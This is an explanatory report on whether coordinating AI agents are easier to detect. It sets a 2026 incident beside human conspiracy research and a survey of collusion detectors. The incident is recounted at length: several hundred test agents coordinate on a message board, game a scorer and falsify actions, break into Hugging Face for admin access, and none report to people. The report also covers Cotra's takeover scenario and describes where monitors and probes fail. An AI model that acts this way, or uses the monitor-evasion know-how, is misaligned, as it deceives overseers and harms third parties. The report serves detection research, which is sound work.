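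Meanwhile, the false belief was spreading on the board. Agents that had seen the worked-out flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would now fail them whatever they did. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag, which steered them away from an answer that would have worked. The belief probably also made agents more willing to sacrifice themselves, since a poisoned agent thought it had little left to lose.

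The error began as a misunderstanding that any single agent could have had after reading the same paper, so it wasn't purely a coordination failure. The group made it worse because hundreds of agents based their work on that mistaken assumption. Having more agents didn't help, because none of them had evidence against it. Copies of one model may be especially prone to such shared mistakes.

### How much did working together help?

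Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The best example is what the group learned about the scorer. A lone agent can't learn from what happens after its run ends, but in a group, one member can finish first so that the rest can learn from the result. Agents could also hand over unfinished work, as the founder did, so a project could continue after any one agent's budget ran out.

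But the group never reached its main goal, a general way to get past the scorer, during the period the investigators examined. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped agents towards their goals and how much distracted them. To find out, someone would have to compare these agents with similar ones that had no message board, and nobody has published such a comparison.

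The attack on Hugging Face seems to have depended on a few discoveries that spread quickly. One agent found both the credentials and the first way to read private files, and another was the first to run commands. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed, although together they gradually opened a path. Much of the work therefore resembled trial and error more than a sequence of dependent steps. The agents shared what worked, so hundreds of them could use each success within hours. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator or similar access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

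The group may have failed to beat the scorer for reasons other than poor coordination. One project built easier versions of the programs that agents had to attack, but never got the access it needed to make the test use them. The group also lost a large share of its agents at the same moment, around 01:30 on July 12, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. By early that morning, the eleven agents that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone. The investigators don't know whether the group would have succeeded if those agents had kept running.

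The incident is strong evidence that coordination failures don't keep a group of agents harmless. Those failures may still offer some protection, since better-organised agents might have gone further.

### What exposed the agents?

The July board was not the first. Agents in training had left notes for one another in Artifactory since May, and OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | Event |
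|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network. Responders trace this to ExploitGym and a message board, but on-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| July 4 | Heavy agent activity makes Artifactory crash |
| July 5 | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
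| July 6 | OpenAI brings a fresh copy of Artifactory online, which clears the message board |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up new message boards |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual account activity at OpenAI, which begins to stop the tests |
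| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face and shuts down the message board |

Side effects of the agents' activity exposed them each time. They scanned a network, crashed a service, used accounts in odd ways and broke into a company that was watching its own systems. None of the main alerts came from someone reading the messages. In June, responders found a board while following up a different alert, but they didn't see it as a reason to stop the test. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or its importance.

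Coordination may have helped cause one of these warnings, since crashing Artifactory took sustained activity from many agents. But the response dealt with a security breach and did not end the group's habit of communicating. Clearing the board set the agents back by about two days. The July 19 alert doesn't show that coordination exposed them, because a single agent misusing the same accounts might also have triggered it.

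Hugging Face was quicker, cutting the agents off about two days after they got into its servers. It detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

OpenAI had even better evidence than the message board in the agents' transcripts, which contained private reasoning where they wrote openly about hacking and belonging to a "swarm". The company already had AI monitors that read this kind of reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, after improving its monitors' ability to spot this sort of behaviour.

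Reading everything without AI would have been a huge job, because the main board's raw records ran to 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, and many transcripts contained millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. They did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent's change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. A company that uses one of its own models to monitor a group of agents could have the same problem.

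No agent in the group reported it to a person, either. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and some saw no easy way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as though the group were the proper authority.

### Agents that were hardly trying to hide

OpenAI took this long to find agents that made little effort to hide from people. The agents often thought about getting past automatic security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid human detection. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately falsified, although these were small tests and the agents were trying to fool the scorer.

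Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the agents could easily have been much stealthier if they had been worried about human investigators instead of the scorer. In a personal commentary, Cotra writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The takeover Cotra fears would start with a rogue deployment inside an AI company, the scenario that METR assessed in early 2026. The rogue agents would recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. Cotra expects the most capable agents to be able to start a rogue deployment by about early 2027, and isn't sure that people will get another warning this clear.

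"More than halfway" is an impression, and there is no agreed scale for checking it. A later event makes the part about newer models more believable. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access, so the earlier agents did not need to recruit them.

Secrecy would probably have made this group harder to organise. The group grew quickly because any agent that found the board could read it, learn the conventions and join an existing project. A group that wanted to stay hidden would have to be more careful about whom it let in, since some agents that found the board called the activity unethical and left. In July, this openness did the group almost no harm, because the agents that left didn't tell anyone.

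## Are larger human conspiracies easier to expose?

The July agents organised themselves quickly because any of them could read the group's message board. People who plot together usually can't communicate so openly. Every contact that helps a covert group do its work also gives an investigator a way to find it, through a tapped phone, a seized letter or a member who talks. Criminologists call this the trade-off between secrecy and efficiency.

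If the 50 workers in Brooks's example all know one another, information spreads quickly, but anyone the police arrest can identify the other 49. If they instead form ten cells of five, and only the cell leaders have contact with other cells, an ordinary member can identify four people and a leader can identify 13. But the cells then know less about each other's work, so mismatches between them become more likely. Baccara and Bar-Isaac modelled this choice mathematically in *How to organize crime* (2008) and found that it can explain both cells and hierarchies in criminal organisations.

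The balance between efficiency and secrecy also depends on how often a group has to act. Morselli, Giguère and Petit argued in 2007 that drug traffickers put efficiency first because they have to keep deliveries moving to earn money, while terrorists can put secrecy first because they can wait a long time for a single attack.

### Who talked to whom in a price-fixing ring

In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment, including General Electric and Westinghouse, secretly agreed on prices. In *The Social-Organization of Conspiracy*, Baker and Faulkner (1993) used archival records to reconstruct the communication networks behind three of these agreements, for switchgear, transformers and turbines.

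Economic theory suggests that a lawful business should decentralise complicated work and run routine work through a hierarchy. The conspirators did the reverse, according to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*. The turbine ring handled the most complicated information and was the most centralised. The switchgear and transformer rings handled routine orders and were decentralised, with a buffer between senior and junior managers. Baker and Faulkner conclude that the need to hide shaped the networks more than efficiency did, although product complexity also mattered.

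Having many direct contacts within a conspiracy raised a manager's chance of a guilty verdict the most, presumably because each contact was a potential witness. Belonging to a decentralised ring also raised the chance of conviction. Top executives were at particular risk in the turbine ring, perhaps because its complicated deals drew them into direct contact with competitors. But investigators had already uncovered all three rings, so the study can't show which kinds of conspiracy stay hidden.

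### Why terrorists keep receipts

*The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013) describes several covert groups that kept extensive records, even though secrecy would seem to favor writing down as little as possible. Members of the Red Brigades, an Italian group active in the 1970s and early 1980s, reported spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. Al Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters. One al Qaeda commander complained that an explosives expert hadn't turned in the receipts from a family trip.

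Some of this paperwork exists to prevent coordination failures. In Belfast in 1973, Gerry Bradley of the Provisional IRA made his subordinates report their proposed operations every day so that units wouldn't get in each other's way. Shapiro thinks the deeper reason is control. Violent groups attract recruits who dislike taking orders, and their leaders can't take an unruly member to court. The leaders therefore ask for reports and receipts, which intelligence agencies can find.

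Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma*, a book from the same year, supports the argument with 108 memoirs from 40 groups and a set of captured al Qaeda in Iraq files. This evidence probably overstates how much covert groups write down, because files can only be captured from groups that kept them.

In a review of the book, Marone (2014) raises a case that fits poorly with the trade-off between secrecy and efficiency. Between 1976 and 1979, the Provisional IRA reorganised into cells, set up an internal security squad and trained members to resist interrogation. It became more secure and more efficient, and its leaders lost little control. Shapiro argues that such innovations are rare. Even so, a badly organised group can apparently improve both at once, so the trade-off is less rigid than it seems.

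### A formula for leaks

None of this work gives a number for how quickly the risk of exposure grows with membership. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula that does, mainly to show how implausible it is that NASA faked the Moon landings or that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer. It assumes that each of N members has the same small chance, p, of leaking the secret in any year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to end the conspiracy. The chance that somebody leaks in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as a constant rate, which gives the chance of exposure within t years:

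chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. To estimate p, Grimes took three real scandals and assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Scandal | People who might have known | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US mass surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
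| Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest estimate, to be generous to the conspirators. The next table applies both the lowest and the highest over ten years.

| Members | Exposed, if p is 4 in a million | Exposed, if p is 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
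| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 32% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

With the lower value of p, keeping the risk of exposure under 5% limits a group to about 2,500 members over five years and only 125 over a century. The choice of p matters a great deal, because a group of 1,000 that is fairly safe in one column is almost certain to be exposed in the other.

The formula also has technical problems. It applies only while membership stays constant, as Grimes (2016) acknowledged five weeks later in *Correction*. The original version allowed the chance of exposure to fall as conspirators died, which can't be right, because an exposed secret stays exposed. The yearly rate also can't rise above 1, so even a billion conspirators would have a 37% chance of keeping the secret through the first year. This limit hardly affects the results for small groups.

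A more serious difficulty is that all three scandals came out. Including conspiracies that nobody has discovered would lower p. Grimes accepts that leaving them out may bias the estimate but thinks the generous headcounts more than make up for it. The figure for PRISM, for example, is the entire staff of the National Security Agency. If only 300 of those 30,000 people knew about the programme, p would be about 100 times higher. Grimes adds that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, but an exposed case can't show how often small conspiracies stay hidden.

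The formula also assumes that leaks are independent. In practice, one member's confession might encourage others to talk, or frighten them into silence.

Leaks don't always expose a conspiracy. Frederic Whitehurst brought the FBI's problems to light, but his superiors ignored the hundreds of letters he wrote them over about five years. People questioned the ethics of the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972. OpenAI's staff learned of a message board in June 2026 and let the tests go on.

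Grimes's formula counts the people who know a secret but ignores how much they communicate, which is its biggest limitation as evidence that coordination makes a group easier to detect. A thousand members who never speak to each other have the same estimated risk as a thousand who talk every day. The results are therefore evidence about the risk of sharing a secret widely, not about the risk of coordinating.

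### Lone plotters and groups

"Too many terrorists spoil the plot," according to PropertyCasualty360's *Lone wolf attacks pose biggest terror threat for Western societies* (2011), an article from the insurance trade press. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), a brief from a terrorism research centre based at the University of Maryland, presents data on American plots from 1980 to 2015 that suggest the opposite.

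| People involved | Plots | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| One | 205 | 49.8% |
| Two or three | 132 | 39.4% |
| Four or more | 138 | 26.8% |

"Unsuccessful" covers plots that the authorities stopped or the plotters cancelled, as well as bombs that didn't work. So lone plotters may fail more often because they have less skill or help, even if the police are no more likely to find them.

The amount of preparation mattered more than the number of people. Plots with two or fewer known preparatory acts, such as meetings or thefts of weapons, failed 32% of the time, while those with more than ten failed 76.5% of the time. START suggests that a group can share these acts among its members, so that no one person attracts much attention, but calls this largely conjecture. The link between preparation and failure may look stronger than it is. Most of the known acts appear in indictments, and a plot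 that the police watched for months will have more known acts than one they never noticed.

*An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) examined the files of 143 convicted attackers. A summary, *Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers* (2024), reports that 30% of lone attackers completed their plan, compared with 40% of those in pairs and 41% of those in groups. Lone attackers were also more likely to signal their intentions online. The sample included only 44 lone attackers, so the difference in completion rates could easily be due to chance. It also left out attackers who died in an attack or whom the police never found.

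Jihadist plots seem to contradict both studies. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017, and 25 of them (21%) had at least some success. Among true or possible "lone wolves", the rate of at least partial success was 63.2%.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how "lone wolf" is defined. The jihadist study counted attackers as true lone wolves only if they had no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow conspirators or supposed sympathisers. Two-thirds of the plots involved one person, but only 14% involved a true lone wolf. Many people who planned to attack alone had therefore been in touch with somebody, sometimes an informant. Contact with others may thus predict detection better than the number of attackers does.

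Larger groups may also attempt more ambitious attacks. *Success Lethality and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda* (Helfstein and Wright, 2011) found that al Qaeda sympathisers, who organised in smaller cells, succeeded more often than al Qaeda's core, but the core's attacks killed and injured far more people. A group can accept a higher risk of failure if success would do enough damage.

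In 2025, most attacks and plots in the EU involved lone actors or small cells using fairly simple methods, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). This doesn't settle whether small groups are harder to detect, because acting alone may just be easier to arrange.

### How often do authorities catch cartels?

Cartels make a useful comparison because their members may have to keep communicating for years. Authorities seem to miss most of them. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, estimated the share they discover with a method that ecologists use to study wild animals. If a biologist marks 100 fish, releases them and finds 20 of them in the next catch, the net is catching about a fifth of the fish. Ormosi applied the same logic to companies that the European Commission caught more than once, and concluded that authorities discover fewer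 than one cartel in five. The true share could be even lower, because companies that have never been caught may be better at avoiding detection.

Earlier studies that Ormosi reviews estimated a cartel's yearly chance of discovery at at most 13% to 17% in the United States between 1961 and 1988, and about 13% in the EU between 1969 and 2007. With a 13% risk each year, a cartel would have an even chance of surviving for five years. These estimates also come from cartels that the authorities eventually caught.

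These rates are still far higher than Grimes's formula suggests. For a cartel of 20 managers, even the highest value of p gives a risk of only about 0.5% a year. The formula leaves out investigators and other outsiders, which probably explains part of the difference. A small group's risk of exposure may depend more on how hard outsiders are looking than on how many members know the secret.

### Guilt, fear and reward

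Some of these findings depend on human motives. People who objected to what was going on exposed all three scandals Grimes studied: Edward Snowden at the National Security Agency, Peter Buxtun in the Tuskegee case and Whitehurst at the FBI. None of the scandals was exposed by accident, so the three cases can't show how often a group without such people would accidentally reveal itself.

Fear and reward matter more in cartels, where leniency programmes offer lighter treatment to a company that reports its own cartel. This gives each member a reason to confess before another does. A 2009 study by Miller found that the American programme introduced in 1993 raised the rate of detection.

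Shapiro's evidence is mixed. As Marone explains the theory, delegation would cause no trouble if every member were fully committed and knew everything the leaders knew. Such a group wouldn't need receipts. Loyal members who lacked information would still need something like Bradley's daily reports, because units can interfere with each other unintentionally.

The jihadist plots give a rough idea of how much detection depends on communication. Of the foiled plots, 36% were foiled mainly by surveillance, 29% by informants, and 17% by tip-offs from the community or family. A tip-off requires someone worried enough to call the police, and an informant has to win a plotter's trust. Surveillance requires neither, and an intercepted message reveals just as much when its sender feels no guilt. Physical preparation can expose a plot even without messages, because stealing weapons leaves evidence.

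## Does coordination make AI agents easier to detect?

An operator can watch AI agents far more closely than the police can watch a human conspiracy. It can log every message and action, measure how much computing each agent uses, and restart an agent from its records under changed conditions to see what it does. With access to the model, it can also examine the internal activity that produces an agent's words. Coordinating agents are easy to catch in some experiments, as this level of access would suggest, but the best detectors do much worse in unfamiliar settings, and some of them respond mostly to something other than collusion.

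### More records than anyone can read

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines which of regulators' methods against cartels would work on AI agents. Monitoring is well suited to agents because an operator can audit groups of them at random, or replay an episode with some of the communication removed to see whether they still act together.

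Agents that coordinate more also produce more material to read, which complicates detection. The investigators of the July 2026 incident had to leave most of the reading to AI. In practice, detection will depend on how well automated monitors work.

Any member of the group might also report the others. *Breaking the Secret*, a 2026 proposal for groups of robots and other embodied agents, would reward such reports. Each agent puts down a deposit, and an agent that exposes a colluding group receives the deposits of the agents it reports. If the report is invalid, the reporting agent loses a deposit of its own. Idowu and colleagues see problems with rewards like this. Agents might file false reports against competitors, and an overseer may struggle to check a report from an opaque model. An agent that learned to collude during training may also have no concept of collusion and so not know there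 is anything to report.

### When every copy stays silent

Grimes's leak formula gives the chance that at least one of N members exposes a group as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is each member's own chance of doing so. This grows quickly with N, but only because the formula assumes that members decide independently. Copies of one model may not. If they all reason in the same way, either every copy reports or none does, and the chance of exposure is simply

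p

however many copies there are.

The table uses an invented p of 1%. In the middle column, all the copies make the same choice half the time and decide independently the other half.

| Agents in the group | Independent | Half and half | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 1% |

Even partial correlation puts a ceiling on the benefit of numbers. In the middle column, the chance of exposure never gets much above 50%.

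In July 2026, none of about 1,200 agents reported the group to a person. If they had decided independently, we could be 95% confident that each agent's chance of reporting was below roughly 0.25%. If their decisions were fully correlated, the silence of 1,200 agents would be little more evidence than the silence of one. Their decisions were presumably partly correlated, because a handful of the agents considered reporting and the rest apparently didn't. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly such decisions are correlated.

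Correlation would help the defender if developers could train a model to report reliably, since every copy would then do so. But in the one relevant result so far, team training made the Avalon-M1 agents report to humans less often, and in one scenario they stopped reporting entirely.

### Reading the agents' internal activity

If agents won't report and their messages look innocent, an operator can look inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces large arrays of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them, such as one associated with lying.

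*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark that tests whether probes can detect collusion. In its core scenarios, a committee of four agents must choose between two options, for instance in a medical or military case. In half of the runs, two of the agents have private instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. The probe gives each agent a score, and the researchers tried five ways of combining the scores or the underlying activations to judge whether the group is colluding. One takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

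They then tested the same probes, without retraining, in two new settings. In one, a blackjack game, an agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through casual table talk. The other mixes six kinds of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news stories.

The table shows the best method's AUROC for each of four models. AUROC is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen collusive run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

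| Model | Committee | Blackjack | Six other scenario types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The blackjack result is impressive because strong Claude models that read only the transcripts couldn't tell the collusive games from the honest ones. Even with worked examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20.

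But the table shows the method that scored best, and an operator would have to choose one before seeing the results. For Qwen, one method was perfect on blackjack and no better than guessing (0.48) on the other scenarios. AUROC also overstates how well a detector would work in continuous use, where false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set so that only 1% of honest runs triggered an alarm, the best method for Llama caught 38% of the collusive runs in the six other scenario types.

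NARCBench also includes a rare direct test of whether larger groups of colluders are easier to detect. Rose and colleagues varied the number of colluders in a group of eight Qwen agents. On the six scenario types, the best method scored 0.64 with two colluders, 0.71 with three and 0.74 with four. This mildly supports the detection argument, though none of the other four methods improved steadily. All these scores are below the 0.88 for two colluders among four agents, so a colluding pair was harder to detect in the larger group.

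In all these tests, someone had told the agents to collude. To see what happens when nobody does, the researchers used another team's setup, in which two agents had to accept or reject each other's work. A bug stopped the agents from sending enough text for a proper check, but they accepted the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. According to an AI judge, they openly stated that they were coordinating in only 2 of those 229.

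That figure may be less alarming than it looks for anyone who relies on reading what agents write, because the researchers aren't sure whether the agents colluded on purpose or just showed poor judgement. Careless agents would have had no plan to state. The probe scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.73, which was not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

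Another possible explanation for the near-perfect scores is that the probes detected an instruction to collude, whether or not the agent acted on it. In NARCBench's committee runs, every colluder's prompt contained such an instruction, and no honest agent's prompt did.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the instruction to collude but refused. The published NARCBench method couldn't distinguish the refusers from the colluders (it scored 0.46). The researchers' rebuilt version of a second published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. They also trained their own probe with refusers included in the training data. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

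A monitor that looks for instructions to collude could have missed the July 2026 agents, which had no such instructions. It would also wrongly flag agents that were told to collude and refused.

In the same study, Mohsin and Rahman also gave a set of agents identical prompts and let each decide whether to join in. A probe trained on those free choices distinguished joiners from refusers with a score of 0.73 even after they removed the instruction, so the activations seem to contain some trace of the decision. As a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. In another test, they trained the collusive goal into the model itself and left every prompt clean. Their probes found those agents almost perfectly (0.995), although they may have detected some other trace of the extra training.

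Reading the public discussion worked far less well. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's preferred option in public before the vote. The best text-based detector the researchers could build caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) likewise found that agents could often identify willing partners through ordinary public discussion without alerting monitors that read all of it.

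Detection also depends on when the test is run. A simple rule that checked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote, but it detected nothing before the vote, when a warning would still have been useful.

### Comparing a partner with an outsider

Another approach ignores what a message seems to mean and looks at who reacts to it. If a message contains a private code, rewording it should change what the intended partner does, but an outsider who doesn't know the code should behave as before. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, turned this into a test that needs only logged prompts and a way to rerun them:

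1. Take a prompt that the suspected partner received, including the other agent's message.
2. Run it several times and record how often the agent raises, holds or lowers its price, or withdraws its offer.
3. Reword the message without changing its meaning, and run the prompt again.
4. Repeat both steps with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that sees the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes.

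The size of each agent's reaction is the total variation distance between its choices before and after the rewording:

reaction = ½ × (sum of the changes in how often it makes each choice)

Suppose the partner holds its price in 90% of runs with the original message and 30% with the reworded one, and lowers it in the rest. The rates of holding and lowering each change by 0.6, so its reaction is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider's reaction is 0, the gap between the two reactions is 0.6.

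Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, running ten markets for each type of collusion. An AI monitor also read all the sellers' messages and judged whether there was collusion.

| Type of market | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets the monitor flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 |
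| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | 10 |
| Covert code | 0.59 | 6 |
| Covert code and stated intention | 0.48 to 0.53 | 9 |

The gap was large whenever there was a code and close to zero otherwise. The monitor flagged more of the honest markets than of the markets with only a code, so its flags were no help in finding the code. It also never identified the colluding pair. Some of the false alarms are debatable, because the sellers in the honest markets talked openly about price floors, which would interest a cartel investigator.

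The test detects collusion only when agents use a private code. In the second type of market, two sellers had a reason to help each other and needed no code, so the test had nothing to detect. The experiment also used only one model, and a script wrote the coded messages, so it doesn't show how often agents would invent a code themselves.

This method is also harder to use with copies, because the outsider is a copy too. If two agents understand each other because of habits they share from training, the outsider has the same habits and will react the same way, which shrinks the gap. Denamganaï suggests trying an outsider from a different model to reveal these shared habits.

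### Plans that agents don't carry out

Messages can also make a group look more dangerous than it is. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) separately measured what agents said and what they did. In one task, agents divided up software jobs that suited some agents better than others. The researchers gave two agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel.

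An AI judge rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. To measure actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is then

advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's rating by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but there may have been no real gain (interval −0.52 to 1.19). The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance, and in 15 when the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

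Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude but then often choose actions that don't carry out the plan. In one case where they looked into the reason, two copies of Kimi K2 that had been trying to collude gained little even when they could choose first. The agents passed up better options, which the researchers attributed to poor coordination. This failure limited the harm, but the agents' messages still revealed that they were trying to collude.

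The increase in collusive talk also needs some caution. In one example, an agent privately tells its partner which job it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which most workplaces would consider good teamwork. Human annotators agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred in a transcript, but less well on whether agents were planning to deceive or manipulate others. The AI judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, so part of the difficulty is in defining these behaviors, not in the monitor.

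An operator does better to check both messages and results. If it reads only messages, it will accuse some groups that do no harm, and if it looks only at results, it may miss a plan until the plan has worked. Auditing the private channel also reduced collusion significantly.

### Acting alike without coordinating

When two companies submit identical bids, investigators get suspicious because it is unlikely to happen by chance. The strength of such evidence is a ratio:

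strength = chance of a match if they coordinated ÷ chance of a match if they didn't

Suppose two people would choose the same unusual file name one time in 1,000 if they hadn't spoken, and every time if they had agreed on it. A match is then 1,000 times as likely if they coordinated. But any two of the Claude copies in Anthropic's game-building experiment had at least a 35% chance of choosing the same branch name. For those copies, a match is at most about three times as likely if they coordinated (1 ÷ 0.35), so it is very weak evidence of coordination.

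Idowu and colleagues say the fundamental challenge in monitoring agents is telling coordination from correlation, because shared training data and similar designs can each make agents appear to coordinate when they don't. For a new kind of task, there may be no known baseline of independent behaviour to compare the agents with. Using a mixture of models would make coincidental matches rarer, so a match would be stronger evidence of coordination.

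Looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) built a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion. This is an advantage because labelled examples exist only for tactics that someone has anticipated. They cite two cases that nobody anticipated, the July incident and one in September 2026 in which 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated to cheat on an evaluation. The detector translates each agent's activations into words and looks for concepts that two agents share but the rest of the group doesn't.

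It scored 0.921 on NARCBench's committee scenarios, averaged over four models, but 0.519 on the six other scenario types, barely better than guessing. Molinari and Bettineschi explain that agents in those six types have different roles, such as one developer and three reviewers. Honest agents with related roles share concepts that the others don't, just as colluders do.

Online services have a related problem with sybils, fake participants that one person secretly controls. Rose and colleagues note that earlier researchers looked for sybils in federated learning, where many separate computers help train one model, by measuring how similar the participants were. One of NARCBench's five methods applies the same measure to agents' activations, and it is the one that was perfect for Qwen on blackjack but no better than guessing on the six other scenario types. Similarity can expose fake accounts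 when genuine users differ from one another, but honest copies of one model are already alike, so an investigator needs more specific evidence.

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a log analysis of an incident it calls the Collusion Wiki, defines seven warning signs and sensibly treats each as imperfect. When an edit shows several signs and needs a single label, rare and specific signs such as exploitation take priority over coordination, the broadest sign.

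### Mostly false alarms

When collusion is rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 groups of agents a month, of which 10 collude. Its detector catches 38% of colluding groups and flags 1% of honest ones, the rates that NARCBench's best method achieved for Llama in unfamiliar scenarios.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 colluding groups | About 4 | About 6 |
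| 99,990 honest groups | About 1,000 | About 98,990 |

Only about one alarm in 260 is real. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the company spends about 500 hours a month to find four of the ten colluding groups.

A second detector with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 10, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But it would also miss more than half of the groups that the first caught, leaving one or two. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent when both detectors examine the same model.

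Larger groups make this worse. Suppose the company examines every agent separately and investigates a group whenever any member looks suspicious. If each honest agent has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a group of 100 honest agents has a 63% chance of at least one. This is the same formula as for leaks, but here the rising probability hurts the defender. The company can raise its threshold for large groups, but that makes each colluder harder to catch.

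Time is more helpful than numbers, because a detector can add up weak evidence over many rounds. Rose and colleagues describe a method that works like a running bet. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each round by a number that reflects how suspicious the round looked:

new score = old score × evidence from this round

The method sets these numbers so that they average no more than 1 when agents are honest. An honest group's score then has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitor runs. If each round of collusion doubled the score, it would pass 100 and set off the alarm in the seventh round, since 2⁷ is 128.

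Rose and colleagues left large-scale testing of this method for later. The guarantee also depends on knowing what honest groups look like. Mohsin and Rahman built their own live monitor with a similar guarantee about false alarms. That guarantee failed when they reworded the prompts, although they found a way to restore it. If such methods work in practice, they will be most useful against groups that must coordinate for a long time. The July 2026 agents, for example, exchanged messages for eleven days, which would have given such a monitor plenty of data.

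## Can failed coordination cause harm by itself?

Monitors built to catch agents colluding against somebody's interests may miss agents that cause harm by failing to work together. If such accidents are common, coordination failures are a hazard as well as a limit on harm. Evidence for this comes from two of Anthropic's experiments and a few unplanned incidents.

### Three agents with conflicting orders

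Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a shared server, and the copies didn't know about one another. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested, and each episode lasted up to four hours.

All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the others', using malicious software that became more aggressive as the conflict continued. Some of it was disguised as another agent's work.

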